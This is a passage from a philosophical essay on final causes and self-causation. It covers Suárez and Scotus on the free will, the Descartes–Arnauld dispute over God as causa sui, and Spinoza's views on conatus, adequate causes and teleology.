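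Suárez seems to have found this point difficult. He calls the final cause in a way the chief of all causes, but he also says that its causality is somehow "moral" and intellectual, while efficient causality is more physical and real. His readers disagree about which remark to emphasise. Cezar (2019) reports in *Suarez precursor de Descartes?* that Schmid thinks Suárez reduced causes in general to efficient causes and so prepared the way for Descartes. Cezar rejects this reading, and *Efficient Cause as Paradigm?* argues that Suárez's definition of a cause does not favour the efficient kind. *A causa final nas Disputas metafísicas de Suarez* (2019) quotes Penner, who finds it clear that Suárez at least *wished* to keep final causes first. Suárez's account of human action supports Penner, since he holds that the will cannot produce any act unless an end attracts it.

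### Scotus and the will that determines itself

Scotus was more concerned to show that the will settles what it does. Trego (2024), in *La fin comme « intention de l'agent »*, argues that he worked through the different senses of "cause" to make room for a free will that can determine itself. Scotus kept the final cause rather than treating every cause as an efficient one, and he followed Avicenna in understanding it as the "intention of the agent". But he held that the will relates to its end freely, and that its object does not necessitate it in any way.

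On this view, the will is the efficient cause, and it alone determines whether the person wills something or its opposite. The end, which exists in the person's thoughts, is what the person acts for. It makes the act a pursuit of health, say, rather than money, but it doesn't determine whether the person will pursue health. So when Scotus calls the will self-determining, he means that it causes its own acts, not that it causes itself to exist or invents the goods it chooses between.

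Suárez's view is close to Scotus's. He says that an end cannot cause anything unless the will lets itself be moved, and that because the will is free, it sometimes chooses a lesser good over a greater one. They differ about whether this freedom has limits. Suárez holds that anyone who saw God clearly could not help loving him, because a good that great overpowers the will. He still regards this as final causation, so he thinks an end can necessitate an act of the will. On Trego's account of Scotus, no end can do this, which would also rule out Aquinas's claim that people necessarily want happiness.

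They also disagree about whether people can will what is evil because it is evil. Suárez attributes to Ockham the view that they can, and reports that Scotus leaned towards it. Suárez calls this view obsolete. He argues that the will exists so that people can seek what suits them, and that it would be at odds with itself if it could pursue something for being unsuitable. He says that even a person who does wrong to test their own freedom is after something that seems useful, namely the test.

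### Deciding whether to keep a promise

Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning the sun is out, and she would much rather go to the beach.

On Suárez's account, Ana has two possible ends and has attained neither. She judges that keeping her word would be good. It need not benefit her, because Suárez counts whatever is fitting for a person as that person's own good, not just what is to their advantage. She also judges that a day at the beach would be pleasant, and pleasure is a real good too. So far neither end has caused anything. Then she decides to help her friend move. Her will produces the decision, and keeping the promise is the final cause of that decision and of her putting on old clothes and catching the bus, neither of which she would want for its own sake today. If her friend has cancelled the move and forgotten to tell her, all of this still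 happens, since she believes there is a promise to keep. If the move goes ahead, that evening she can enjoy having kept her word, and the end, which now exists, causes the enjoyment.

Ana could also have gone to the beach. Keeping the promise might be the greater good, but Suárez says she can pass it over simply because she is not bound to will it. She would not have to find anything bad about keeping the promise, though she would have to in order to *hate* the idea. If she had gone, the beach would have been the final cause, because her will would have let itself be moved by the lesser good.

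On Scotus's account, Ana might have the same thoughts. Keeping the promise and going to the beach both exist in her mind as things she could act for, and neither necessitates her will. Her will determines itself to one of them, and nothing about the promise or the beach settles which. If she helps her friend, she does it for the sake of keeping her word, so the end still explains what she is doing.

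The two accounts differ more clearly if Ana breaks the promise out of spite. Suppose she has no interest in the beach, but stays at home and lets her friend down just because doing so is wrong. If Suárez is right about which way Scotus leaned, Scotus could accept that description. Suárez would look for some good that she saw in it, such as revenge for an old slight or the pleasure of doing as she likes. He could usually find one, but being able to suggest a hidden benefit does not show that Ana was after it, so the example does not prove his point.

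A harder question for both of them is why Ana helped her friend *instead of* going to the beach. The promise explains what she was acting for when she helped, but the beach would have explained that equally well if she had gone there. Scotus can say that her will determined itself, but he would have said that whichever she chose. Suárez can say that her will let the promise move it, but he would have said something similar about the beach if she had gone. In Suárez's example of a person who sees God clearly, the end does explain why the person does not choose otherwise, but only because it leaves the will nothing to determine.

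## God as the cause of his own existence: Descartes and Spinoza

Aquinas allowed that a free person is *causa sui* in acting, but he denied that anything, even God, causes its own existence. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza used the phrase to mean "cause of itself" and applied it to God's existence.

### Two meanings of "from itself"

Descartes published his *Meditations* in 1641 together with objections from other scholars and his replies. In the third meditation he asks where his existence comes from. He argues that if he had given it to himself, he would also have given himself every perfection he can think of, and he would not doubt or lack anything. Since he does both, his existence must come from something else. If that thing depends on another, the series eventually leads to something that exists "from itself". This being would have given itself every perfection,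 so it is God.

Johannes Caterus, a Dutch theologian, asked what "from itself" meant and distinguished two senses, as presented in Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of the exchange, *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006). In the positive sense, a thing that exists from itself causes its own existence. In the negative sense, it does not get its existence from anything else. Caterus could not remember anyone using the phrase positively, but Descartes's argument seemed to need that sense, because a being that gave itself existence might also give itself every perfection. A being that merely had no outside cause would never have had the chance to choose what it would be like.

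Caterus had heard a different argument from Suárez, that every limit comes from a cause, so a thing without a cause has no limits. This did not convince Caterus, because he thought a limit can come from a thing's own nature. Something that is hot by nature is hot and not cold, even if nothing made it.

Descartes defended the positive sense. He agreed that nothing can be its own efficient cause if such a cause must come before its effect or differ from it. But he denied that it must come before, because, he argued, a cause is strictly a cause only while it is producing its effect. He also held that we can ask of anything why it exists and, if it has no efficient cause, why it does not need one. For God, his answer was that God's power is so great that he needs no help to exist, which makes him "in a way" his own cause.

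Descartes appealed to power because he thought that things need support to go on existing. On his view, a created thing needs its cause for as long as it exists, as a song needs its singer. He reasoned that the parts of time do not depend on one another, so a thing's existing now does not guarantee that it will exist in a minute. Something has to keep it in existence, which amounts to creating it afresh. He asked readers to look for a power in themselves that could keep them in existence for one second, and expected them to find none. If we said that a stone existed "from itself", we would only be admitting that we knew of no cause for it, but when we say this of God, Descartes thought, we are referring to something in God that explains why he exists.

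He also argued that without self-causation we could never reach a first cause, because for any cause we proposed, we could ask what had caused it.

### Arnauld's objection

Antoine Arnauld, then a doctoral student of theology, noticed a gap in this defence. In the fourth set of objections in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, he points out that Descartes had argued that an efficient cause need not come before its effect, but not that the two can be the same thing.

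Arnauld thought that a cause must be different from its effect, because causation relates two things. He added a version of the priority objection: nobody can give what he does not have, so God could give himself existence only if he already had it, and then he would have no reason to give it.

He also used Descartes's view of preservation against him. If keeping something in existence means continually creating it, and nothing can create itself, then nothing can keep itself in existence. Besides, an eternal being has no before or after, so there is no point in asking why it *continues* to exist.

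The argument about two things is weaker than the argument about giving, because some relations hold between a thing and itself, as when a barber shaves himself.

In Arnauld's own explanation, God exists because existence belongs to his essence, so he needs no efficient cause. Arnauld compared this to a triangle. Nobody looks for an efficient cause of its angles adding up to two right angles, because that follows from what a triangle is.

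### The circle and the polygon

Descartes replied that he had never meant that God was his own efficient cause in the strict sense. He had qualified the claim with "in a way", and meant that God's essence is the reason God needs no efficient cause. Since this explains God's existence by what God is, he now said that God exists from himself as from a formal cause. But he refused to say that God has no cause at all. He proposed a third possibility between an efficient cause in the strict sense and no cause, "the positive essence of a thing", and thought we could extend the concept of an efficient cause to cover it.

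He compared this to the way geometers treat a circle as a polygon with indefinitely many sides. A regular hexagon drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, has a perimeter exactly three times the circle's diameter. With 96 sides the perimeter is about 3.141 times the diameter, and adding more sides brings the perimeter as close as we like to the circumference. Some results about polygons therefore carry over to circles. The area of a regular polygon is half its perimeter times the distance from its centre to a side, and the area of a circle is half its circumference times its radius. Other features of polygons, such as having corners, do not carry over.

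In Descartes's comparison, an ordinary efficient cause is like a polygon and God's essence is like a circle. Both explain why something exists, but the difference between cause and effect does not carry over to God. Descartes thought the comparison could not mislead anybody on this point, because nobody would believe that God was different from himself. He pointed out that Archimedes had proved properties of the sphere by comparing it to a solid with flat faces, and that nobody criticised him for it.

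The comparison shows that extending a concept to a case that lacks one of its usual features can be useful. But geometers can justify extending the concept of a polygon to the circle, because each added side brings the polygon closer to the circle. It is hard to see what the matching series of causes would be, since a cause cannot become gradually less distinct from its effect until the two are identical. Descartes therefore needed another reason for treating God's essence as similar to an efficient cause. He argued that essence and existence are the same in God, so whatever accounts for the essence accounts for the existence. But Arnauld had used the same premise to show that God needs no cause.

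By this point they both thought that God exists because of his essence. They disagreed mainly about whether to call this causation. Descartes had a reason to insist on the word, because he wanted to prove God's existence from God's effects. He argued that someone who does not yet know that God exists must be able to ask for the cause of anything, and cannot exempt God in advance. Melamed (2021) suggests in *Spinoza on Causa Sui* that this may be why Descartes would not give up the idea.

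Carraud (2022), in *Una doppia mostruosità* ("A Double Monstrosity"), finds Descartes's position close to a contradiction. Descartes speaks of "the cause or reason" why God needs no cause, so he treats the reason for the absence of a cause as a cause. Carraud thinks the phrase also implies that to make a thing intelligible is to give its cause. If so, a God without a cause would be unintelligible.

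### Self-causation in Spinoza's *Ethics*

Spinoza read the *Objections and Replies* carefully, and at first he avoided the idea of self-causation. Melamed notes that Spinoza called God "uncreated" in his early works, and wrote in one of them that nothing contains a cause that would enable it to make itself. But the *Ethics*, his main work, published in 1677 after his death, begins by defining a cause of itself. In George MacDonald Ross's translation (1998), it is "that of which its essence involves existence", or whose nature we can conceive only as existing. R. H. M. Elwes's older translation, in Project Gutenberg's edition (1997), has "self-caused". According to Melamed, Spinoza changed his view because he came to think that everything must have a reason for existing or for not existing, and an uncaused God would have been an exception.

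The definition does not establish that anything is self-caused, so Spinoza argues for this from the idea of a substance, something that exists in itself and that we can understand without the concept of anything else. We cannot understand an effect without understanding its cause. If something else produced a substance, we would have to understand the substance through that other thing, and it would not be a substance. Spinoza concludes that nothing else can produce a substance and that it must therefore cause itself. This last step assumes that everything has a cause, since otherwise a substance might have none.

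Spinoza states the assumption openly in one of his proofs that God exists. He says that there must be a cause or reason for a thing's existence or nonexistence, and that this must lie either in the thing's nature or outside it. Square circles don't exist because their nature is contradictory, while whether a particular triangle exists depends on the rest of the physical world. If God did not exist, something would have to prevent him from existing. Anything outside God that could do this would be a substance with a different nature, but such a substance would have nothing in common with God, so it could neither give him existence nor take it away. A reason within God's nature would have to be a contradiction, and Spinoza says it is absurd to attribute one to a perfect being. He concludes that nothing prevents God from existing, and therefore that God exists.

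A reader can accept that non-existence needs a reason and still doubt the end of this proof, because calling a being perfect does not show that its nature is consistent. We can also describe a number as the largest whole number, although no such number could exist.

Spinoza does not think human beings cause their own existence. If exactly 20 people existed, human nature could not explain why there were 20 and not 19, because the definition of a human being does not include the number 20. The explanation must lie outside them, and so must the cause of each one's existence. The same is true of any kind of thing that could have several members. Spinoza concludes that God is the only substance and that everything else exists in God, so his God is not a person who made the world from outside. As Forsyth (1948) explains in *Spinoza's Doctrine of God in Relation to His Conception of Causality*,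 Spinoza identifies God with the whole of reality and writes of "God or Nature".

### An efficient cause or a formal one

Spinoza's definition of *causa sui* does not specify a kind of cause, and his readers disagree about which he meant. Melamed argues that he meant an efficient cause. The term "formal cause" appears only once in the *Ethics*. Spinoza's proof that substance causes itself first shows that nothing else *produces* a substance, as an efficient cause would. If the assumption that everything has a cause allowed other kinds of cause, something else might cause a substance without producing it, and the proof would fail. In a letter of 1675, Spinoza also says that a proper definition should express a thing's efficient cause, which can be internal or external, and he applies this to God.

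Other scholars think Spinoza's causes are closer to formal causes. In *Spinoza's Essentialist Model of Causation*, Viljanen (2008) argues that key passages in Spinoza closely resemble Suárez's account of emanation, the way a thing's features flow from its essence. He therefore connects Spinoza with this late Scholastic theory of the formal cause rather than with the mechanical sciences. According to Melamed, Carraud defended a similar reading in a 2002 book. This reading fits Spinoza's claim that everything follows from God's nature just as it follows from a triangle's nature that its angles equal two right angles. Arnauld had used that example to show that a thing can have a property without an efficient cause.

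I think the best answer is that Spinoza meant both.

Spinoza argues that we can infer a thing's properties from its definition, and that infinitely many things therefore follow from God's nature. He immediately concludes that God is the *efficient* cause of all of them. He also calls God the efficient cause of the essences of things, which Descartes had attributed to formal causes. Melamed agrees that Spinoza used efficient causes to explain what earlier philosophers had explained by other kinds of cause. God's essence produces his existence, as an efficient cause would, but does so simply by being what it is, like a formal cause.

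This helps Spinoza answer some of the older objections. One, familiar from Aquinas, is that nothing can be both actual and potential in the same respect. Melamed replies that Spinoza rejects the idea of potentiality behind this objection and does not think causing has to take time. His God never passes from not existing to existing. Spinoza could answer Arnauld in a similar way. If God's existence follows from his essence, God does not give himself something he first lacked.

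But it is not obvious that existence can follow from an essence at all. We can work out from the nature of a triangle what any triangle must be like, but not whether any triangles exist. Caterus had raised this problem for another of Descartes's proofs. He said that even if the concept of a perfect being includes existence, it follows only that the two concepts are inseparable.

Melamed also warns against relying on the feeling that self-causation is impossible. Medieval and early modern philosophers found it obvious that nothing is a part of itself, but modern theories of parts and wholes allow a thing to be part of itself. The warning is fair, though these theories do this by counting the whole as a limiting case of a part. Descartes extended the word "cause" in a similar way, which leaves open whether the extended word still explains anything.

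### Whether "self-caused" only means "necessary"

A critic could object that Spinoza's definition makes "self-caused" another way of saying "necessary". If God's essence involves existence, God must exist, and it is not clear what the word "cause" adds. Forsyth reports a related criticism from Jacques Maritain, that Spinoza turned logical necessity into a thing.

For Spinoza, "self-caused" cannot mean the same as "necessary", because he thinks that everything is necessary. If a triangle exists now, the order of nature made it impossible for it not to exist. God and the triangle are therefore both necessary, but only God is self-caused, because his necessity comes from his own nature.

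The critic might reply that this means only that God is necessary and that nothing else makes him so, which is Caterus's negative sense again. Spinoza's best answer is in a note to the twenty-fifth proposition, where he says that God causes all things in the same sense in which he causes himself. Koistinen (2025), in *Cause of Itself*, says that for Spinoza self-causation is a key to understanding how God causes everything else. If God really produces trees and people, and causes himself in the same sense, then his self-causation must be more than the lack of an outside cause.

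But the comparison also works in the other direction. If God causes himself only in the sense that his essence includes existence, then perhaps he causes trees only in the sense that they follow from his essence, as a theorem follows from a definition. It is then unclear how anything comes to exist. Forsyth answers that for Spinoza logic is one aspect of reality, so what is necessary for thought is also true of what exists. This is a large assumption, and without it, calling God self-caused identifies the supposed source of his necessity but does not explain how an essence could bring about existence.

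### A free cause without an aim

Spinoza calls a thing free if it exists by the necessity of its own nature alone and if it alone determines itself to act. He calls a thing compelled if something else determines it, so the opposite of freedom is compulsion, not necessity. Unlike Aquinas's maxim, Spinoza's definition requires independence in existing as well as in acting, and he concludes that only God is a free cause.

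Many people thought that God was free because he could have chosen not to create what he did. Spinoza replied that this is like saying that God could stop a triangle's angles from adding up to two right angles. He thought his opponents' view limited God's power, because it implied that God understands infinitely many things that he could create but never will.

Spinoza's God is free and causes himself, but he has no aims. Nothing prompts him to act except the perfection of his own nature. In the appendix to the first part of the *Ethics*, which Forsyth quotes, Spinoza argues that if God acts for an end, "he necessarily seeks something of which he stands in need". A perfect being needs nothing, so God cannot act for an end.

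This argument fits Aquinas's sick man, who wants the health he lacks, but people do not always act to fill a lack. A teacher may explain her subject because she wants to share what she knows. A believer could say that God created the world for a similar reason. Spinoza might answer that the teacher still lacks students who understand, but the believer need not agree that wanting good things for others is a defect.

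Spinoza's better reason for denying that God acts for ends is that understanding and will do not belong to God's nature. If they did, he says, they would share only a name with ours, as the constellation called the Dog does with the animal that barks. Suárez had held that an end can move an agent only if the agent judges it to be good and then wills it. Spinoza's God does not judge or will in this way, so an end cannot move him. The world follows from his nature without any aim, as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of a triangle.

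Forsyth accepts that Spinoza rejects final causes, but tries to keep something like one in Spinoza's system. He suggests that if we speak of a divine purpose at all, it can only be that God's perfection expresses itself in finite beings that share in it. This may describe the result correctly, but a result is an aim only if something acts for the sake of it, and Spinoza's God does not produce finite beings in order to express his perfection.

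Spinoza's God causes his own existence but does not act for the sake of anything, whereas Aristotle's free man existed for his own sake even though his parents brought him into existence. So even if Spinoza's argument succeeds, being self-caused in his sense would not give an agent aims of its own. Howison borrowed the phrase *causa sui* partly from Spinoza, but he used it for a mind moved by its own ideal, which is the kind of causation Spinoza had denied to God.

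## Human striving without final causes: Spinoza

Spinoza gave *causa sui* its best-known definition, but his views are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents determine themselves through their aims. He argued that even when people, unlike God, act for the sake of something, the only causes at work are efficient ones. He thought that people can determine themselves only to the extent that what they do follows from their own nature, and that they choose neither that nature nor what it strives for.

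### Why people believe that nature has purposes

Spinoza begins the appendix to the first part of the *Ethics* by explaining how people came to believe in final causes. He starts from two facts he expects everyone to accept, that people are born ignorant of the causes of things and that they want what is useful to them and are aware of wanting it. Because they are aware of their wants but not of what causes them, they think they are free. And because they always act for their own advantage, they ask only what an event was for, and are satisfied once they hear the answer.

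They then notice many useful things that they did not make, such as eyes for seeing, teeth for chewing and the sun for light. Because they have to prepare useful things for themselves, they suppose that some ruler of nature prepared these for them. Storms, earthquakes and diseases do not fit this belief, so people attribute them to the gods' anger. People see disasters strike the pious and the impious alike, but they find it easier to say that the gods' reasons are beyond human understanding than to look for a new explanation.

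Spinoza thought this history already counted against the belief, but people can reach a true belief for bad reasons. The history also fits some versions of the belief better than others. Aristotle's explanation of teeth, for example, did not depend on a maker's kindness to human beings.

Spinoza's main argument against final causes is that everything follows from God's nature by necessity, so purposes explain nothing. But necessity alone doesn't rule out purposes, because the hands of a clock have to move as they do and still move in order to show the time. Spinoza could answer that this purpose belongs to the clockmaker, and that nature has no maker outside it.

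He also complains that belief in final causes turns nature upside down. He holds that God's direct effects are the most perfect, and that effects become less perfect the more steps separate them from him. If God had made the earlier things for the sake of the later ones, the last things would be the best. McDonough (2011), in *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy*, reads this as a complaint about the order of perfection, not an argument against every explanation that refers to ends.

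In a well-known example from the appendix, a stone falls from a roof and kills a man. Someone who sees God's purpose in this asks how so many circumstances could have come together by chance. If you reply that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past, he asks why the wind blew just then and why the man was there. If you say that the sea had been rough and a friend had invited the man, he asks for the causes of those too, and so on until you give up and appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance". This does not show that nobody intended the result, but it is a good criticism of the argument, since being unable to finish a list of causes is not evidence that somebody did.

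### The builder's appetite

Most of these arguments are about God and nature. But the appendix also says that people always act for an end, so human beings, at least, might seem to have final causes.

In the preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza argues that when we call living in a house the final cause of the house, we can mean only that a man imagined the comforts of life at home and so had an appetite to build a house. The appetite existed before the house and produced it, which makes it an efficient cause. A few pages later he defines an end, "for the sake of which we do something", as an appetite.

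This avoids Suárez's dilemma about how an end can cause anything before it exists, because the only cause needed is the appetite, which the man already has. Hume later explained purposes in much the same way.

Spinoza adds that people treat the appetite as a *first* cause because they do not know what caused it. The builder may think his house began with his wanting one, but perhaps he wanted one because he had spent a winter in a draughty room or because his brother had just built one, and those events had causes too. Aristotle had traced actions back to choice and desire, but for Spinoza the causes go back further than the desire.

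### Wanting things before judging them good

Suárez would have said that Spinoza had left out the good that the builder sees in a house.

In a note to the ninth proposition of the third part of the *Ethics*, Spinoza says that we judge something to be good because we strive for it and want it, not the other way around. McDonough illustrates this with Spinoza's own examples. A miser thinks that plenty of money is the best thing there is because he desires money. An envious person is pleased by other people's unhappiness, and so sees as good what everyone else sees as bad. Spinoza also points out that the same music can be good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf.

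One objection is that people often come to want something after learning that it is good. The woman whose doctor recommended walking wanted to walk only after judging that it would be good for her heart. Spinoza can reply that she already wanted to be healthy and called walking good because it served that desire.

A harder case is a man who believes it would be good to forgive his brother but has no wish to do so. Spinoza holds that knowing something to be good or bad *is* a conscious feeling of pleasure or pain. He would therefore say that the man has some desire to forgive, but that his resentment is stronger. This also explains how people can see the better course and follow the worse one. For Spinoza, a true judgement can restrain an emotion only by being a stronger emotion itself, not just by being true. The difficulty is that we can always suppose a weak desire that the man has not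 noticed, just as Suárez could always suppose a hidden benefit.

If Spinoza is right, an ideal cannot attract people by its goodness, because it is good for them only if they already want it. This does not make people the source of their own values, because Spinoza does not think they are the source of the wants on which those values depend.

### Striving to continue in existence

Spinoza traces these wants to a striving, in Latin *conatus*, that he attributes to everything that exists. His argument has four steps:

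1. Only something outside a thing can destroy it, because the definition of a thing states what it is and contains nothing that would take that away.
2. A thing cannot contain parts or features that could destroy it.
3. Each thing therefore opposes whatever could destroy it and, as far as it can by its own power, strives to continue in existence.
4. This striving is the thing's actual essence, because what a thing can do is whatever follows from its nature.

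Spinoza calls this striving "will" when he considers it in the mind alone and "appetite" when he considers it in mind and body together. Desire is appetite that a person is conscious of.

Suicide looks like a counterexample to the first step. Spinoza replies that people kill themselves only when outside causes overcome them. Someone may twist a man's sword hand and force the blade into his heart. A tyrant may order a man to open his veins, as happened to Seneca, who chose the lesser evil. Or hidden outside causes may so disorder a person's imagination and body that they take on a contrary nature. In this last case the disorder is in the person's own mind and body, so "outside" has to mean "foreign to the person's essence" rather than outside the skin. It is then hard to see what could count as evidence against Spinoza's claim.

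The third step has a different problem. A thing might contain nothing that would destroy it and still do nothing to protect itself. Harrop (2025), in *Spinoza on Teleology, Action, and Explanatory Overdetermination*, reports a criticism of this kind by Jonathan Bennett. According to Bennett, Spinoza shows that whatever a thing strives by its own power to do helps to preserve it, but then uses the converse, that a thing strives to do whatever would help to preserve it. The first claim is true of a rabbit that sits still while a fox approaches, provided the rabbit does not strive to do anything harmful. Only the converse implies that the rabbit will try to run. Don Garrett, another commentator, has reconstructed Spinoza's argument so that it supports the converse.

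For Spinoza, this striving takes the place that Aristotle gave to a last end. He says that nobody strives to preserve themselves for the sake of anything else, and that no virtue is more basic than this striving. It includes more than staying alive, since the mind also strives to increase its power to act and, insofar as it reasons, to understand.

People do not choose this striving, but neither is it added to what they already are. Aquinas held that God gave people their desire for happiness, whereas for Spinoza no person could exist without this striving. It therefore belongs to the agent in the strongest possible sense, although the agent did nothing to bring it about.

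### When an action comes from one's own nature

If everybody strives by nature, we still need to distinguish when a person acts from when something merely happens to them. Spinoza does this with the idea of an adequate cause, a cause through which we can clearly understand its effect. If we cannot understand the effect through that cause alone, it is an inadequate, or partial, cause. People *act* when they are the adequate cause of something that happens in them or outside them, and they are passive when they are only a partial cause.

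Suppose a woman flinches at a clap of thunder. She is passive, because we cannot understand the flinch from her nature without also mentioning the thunder. Suppose she then works out that two numbers must have the same remainder when divided by seven, because their difference is a multiple of seven. She is active in reaching this conclusion, because it follows from other things she understands, and we can explain why she reached it without mentioning anything outside her mind.

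Spinoza thought that nobody could be active all the time. Human beings are parts of nature, and the power of outside causes infinitely exceeds their own. A person who underwent only changes that followed from their own nature would never die.

But it is not clear that anybody can be active. Robinson (2022), in *Spinoza and the Possibility of Adequate Ideas*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true, although Spinoza seems to accept each of them. The first is that an idea is adequate in someone's mind only if none of its causes, however remote, lie outside that mind. The second is that human beings have some adequate ideas. The third is that every idea in a human mind has causes outside it, because each finite thing depends on others in an endless series, as the woman doing arithmetic depended on a teacher and the teacher on parents.

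Bennett proposed that only an idea's immediate causes have to be inside the mind. Robinson objects that this would let an adequate idea come from an inadequate one, which Spinoza rules out. Robinson thinks Spinoza gives up the claim that every idea has outside causes. Spinoza's friend Johan Bouwmeester asked him whether our thoughts are subject to chance, as our bodies are. Spinoza replied in 1666 that our clear and distinct perceptions arise only from other clear and distinct perceptions in us, and depend on our own nature and its fixed laws, and that only our other perceptions depend on fortune.

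This would mean that the teacher did not cause the woman's understanding, though he may have caused her to hear the words. That is somewhat plausible, because a pupil who merely repeats a proof does not understand it. But outside causes still seem to determine whether she ever thinks about remainders. On Robinson's reading, one thing she understands leads to another, but it does not follow that she is the cause of having a mind that can do this.

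### The stone that thinks it is free

Spinoza's best-known example of an agent that is wrong about its freedom comes from a letter to Georg Hermann Schuller. Spinoza Web's record, *Benedictus Spinoza, de to Georg Hermann Schuller*, dates the letter to after 8 October 1674. Schuller had passed on objections from Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who agreed with Descartes that people are free when no outside cause constrains them.

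Spinoza asks his readers to imagine a stone that keeps moving after something has pushed it. Suppose that the stone can think as it moves, and knows that it is trying as hard as it can to keep moving. Because it is aware of its effort but not of what caused it, the stone will believe that it is completely free and that it keeps moving only because it wants to. Spinoza says that the freedom people boast of is the same. A baby thinks that it freely wants milk, an angry child that he freely wants revenge, and a drunk man that he freely says things he will later regret.

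The stone is right that it is trying to keep moving and that nobody is making it move against its will. Its mistake is to think that its wish explains the motion, when the push explains both the motion and the wish to continue it. If the stone learned of the push, it could still want to move, but it would no longer have a reason to think that the wanting came first.

The example shows that feeling free is no evidence that our desires lack causes, since the stone would feel free too. To show that our desires do have causes, Spinoza relies instead on his general view that every finite thing has an outside cause. A critic might object that a stone cannot consider stopping, whereas a person can compare reasons and change course. Spinoza says that his point applies to any individual thing, however complicated. In his view, comparing reasons is one more event with causes, though it may explain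 why people move less predictably than stones.

Tschirnhaus had claimed that his reasons for writing led him to write but did not force him to. Spinoza granted that people are sometimes free if being forced means acting against their will, but he replied that the causes had made it necessary for Tschirnhaus to *want* to write. Spinoza could accept Aquinas's argument that nobody can force a person to will something, and add that causes do not have to force a will that they produce.

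Tschirnhaus also worried that Spinoza's view would excuse all wickedness. Spinoza answered that wicked people are just as harmful, and just as much to be feared, if they are wicked by necessity. This gives us a reason to protect ourselves from them, but it does not settle whether they deserve blame.

### A model of human nature

Despite all this, Spinoza recommends something that looks like an ideal. He introduces it in the preface that contains the example of the house.

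Spinoza begins with the word "perfect", which he thinks first meant "finished". People called a house perfect when its builder had completed what he intended. Later they formed general ideas of what houses ought to be like, and called a house perfect if it matched their idea. Then they treated natural things in the same way, as if nature worked from models and sometimes failed to match them. Spinoza thinks nature has no models, and that "good" and "bad" do not describe anything in things themselves.

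He keeps the words "good" and "bad" anyway, because people want to form an idea of a human being to look to as a model. He calls something good if we know for certain that it is a means of coming closer to this model, and bad if we know for certain that it hinders us. Coming closer means gaining more power to act while keeping the nature one has. Turning into something else would destroy the thing that changed, as a horse would be destroyed whether it became a man or an insect.

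A person could use such a model as a guide, for example by practising patience to become more like it. *The Issue Of Teleology In Spinoza* (Carvalho, 2020) quotes a later passage of the *Ethics* in which Spinoza advises people to adopt reliable maxims for living. He says that someone too fond of esteem, for instance, should think about what esteem is properly for.

But Spinoza would explain the model's influence in the same way as the builder's house. A person's present idea of the model and desire to become like it are efficient causes. The perfected person does not exist and so causes nothing. The model's goodness cannot attract anyone to it either, because Spinoza defines "good" as what leads to the model, and people form the model because they already want to. They have to find out rather than decide what the model should contain, because what increases a person's power depends on human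 nature.

Spinoza gives his advice about maxims to people who do not yet have perfect knowledge of their emotions. This suggests that the model is an aid for people who are still partly passive. If so, someone whose actions all followed from understanding would have no use for it.

### Whether any purposes survive

Commentators disagree about whether Spinoza rejected purposes altogether or only some mistaken ideas about them. The dispute concerns *teleology*, the explanation of things by their ends or likely results. Bennett called Spinoza's rejection of final causes "a famous fact", but Edwin Curley, Garrett and Martin Lin have all argued that his philosophy allows some form of teleology.

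Both sides can quote the *Ethics*. The appendix calls all final causes "human fictions", but it also says that people always act for an end. Elsewhere Spinoza says that we strive to bring about whatever we imagine will lead to joy, and Carvalho notes that Spinoza also speaks of the "ultimate end" of a person who lives by reason. According to McDonough, Curley points out that the Latin verb for "strives" can also mean "tends". A heavy object tends to fall without having the centre of the earth as its goal, so the verb does not settle the matter.

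Bennett thinks that Spinoza had no place for purposes because, on Spinoza's account, what a thought is about cannot affect what it causes. For Spinoza, a thought and the matching state of the body are the same thing seen in two ways. As Harrop explains in discussing Bennett, the bodily state has its effects through features such as shape and motion, so the fact that the builder's thought is about a house would play no part in moving his arms. Garrett thinks instead that what a thought represents can affect what it causes, even though everything in the physical world also works mechanically.

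Harrop argues that Spinoza rejected teleology wholesale, even if Bennett is wrong about thoughts. He relies on three of Spinoza's views:

- **Naturalism.** The same laws apply to everything, so either all things act for ends or none do.
- **Action.** We are active to the extent that we have adequate ideas.
- **Adequate causes.** An effect can have only one adequate cause.

Harrop starts from Spinoza's example of the builder, in which the final cause of the house is *nothing more than* an appetite and is *really* an efficient cause. Harrop thinks this wording would be very odd if Spinoza had meant the appetite to be both an efficient and a final cause. Harrop concludes that at least one case of striving has no end and, by naturalism, that no striving has one.

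He then argues that we cannot have something as an end and also be active, in Spinoza's strict sense, in producing it. To have something as an end, we must think of it as lying in the future. For Spinoza, this means joining an image of it to an image of a future time, and ideas that depend on imagination are inadequate. But if we are active in producing something, we can understand it adequately through our own nature.

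The claim about adequate causes rules out Leibniz's compromise, which was that everything in the world has two explanations that never conflict, one by efficient causes and one by final causes. Harrop points out that Spinoza thought the laws of motion and rest were enough to explain what an appetite does, considered as a state of the body. If that explanation is complete, there cannot be another one in terms of ends.

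Much of this depends on the all-or-nothing reading of naturalism, which other commentators use to reach the opposite conclusion. McDonough finds it very hard to deny that people act for ends, since they work to earn a living and move to escape persecution. If they do, and the same laws apply to everything, then all finite things act for ends. McDonough does not think this commits Spinoza to a God with purposes, because finite things strive against forces that might destroy them, and nothing could threaten God. Carvalho replies that finite things are only ways in which God exists, so what they do is God's activity in a limited form and cannot have ends if God's activity has none.

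Naturalism therefore does not settle the question without an independent view of whether the builder has an end, which depends partly on what counts as teleology. Garrett considers the possibility that an action is teleological if its cause is a present thought of a future result. Harrop does not count such an action as teleological, because the thought comes at the beginning of the process and only represents its result. This disagreement resembles the medieval one about whether the final cause was the bath in the bather's mind or the bath in the town.

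Harrop's reading fits the passage about the house better. However, the passage shows that the builder's aim affects what he does only through an appetite he already has, not that he has no aim in the ordinary sense of something he is trying to get. A reading more generous to human ends would still not help someone who wants an ideal to attract an agent by its goodness. McDonough thinks that Spinoza kept human ends but rejected the older view that a thing's goodness can explain why it comes about.

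### Becoming more self-determined

Human beings can never be completely free by Spinoza's definition, because other things bring them into existence. But they can act from their own nature to a greater or lesser degree.

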